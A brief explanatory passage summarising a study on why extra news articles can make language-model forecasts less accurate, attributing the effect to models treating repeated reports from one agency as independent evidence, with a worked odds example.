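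*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that giving models more news can make their forecasts less accurate. The researchers tested models on 500 questions from prediction platforms, of which 15% turned out "yes". To exclude later information, they dated each article by when a program had collected it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Repetition is a likely cause of the lower accuracy. Ten articles based on the same agency report contain little more evidence than one, but a model that treats them as independent will become far too confident. If it starts at a probability of 15% and doubles the odds for each article, it will reach more than 99% after ten.
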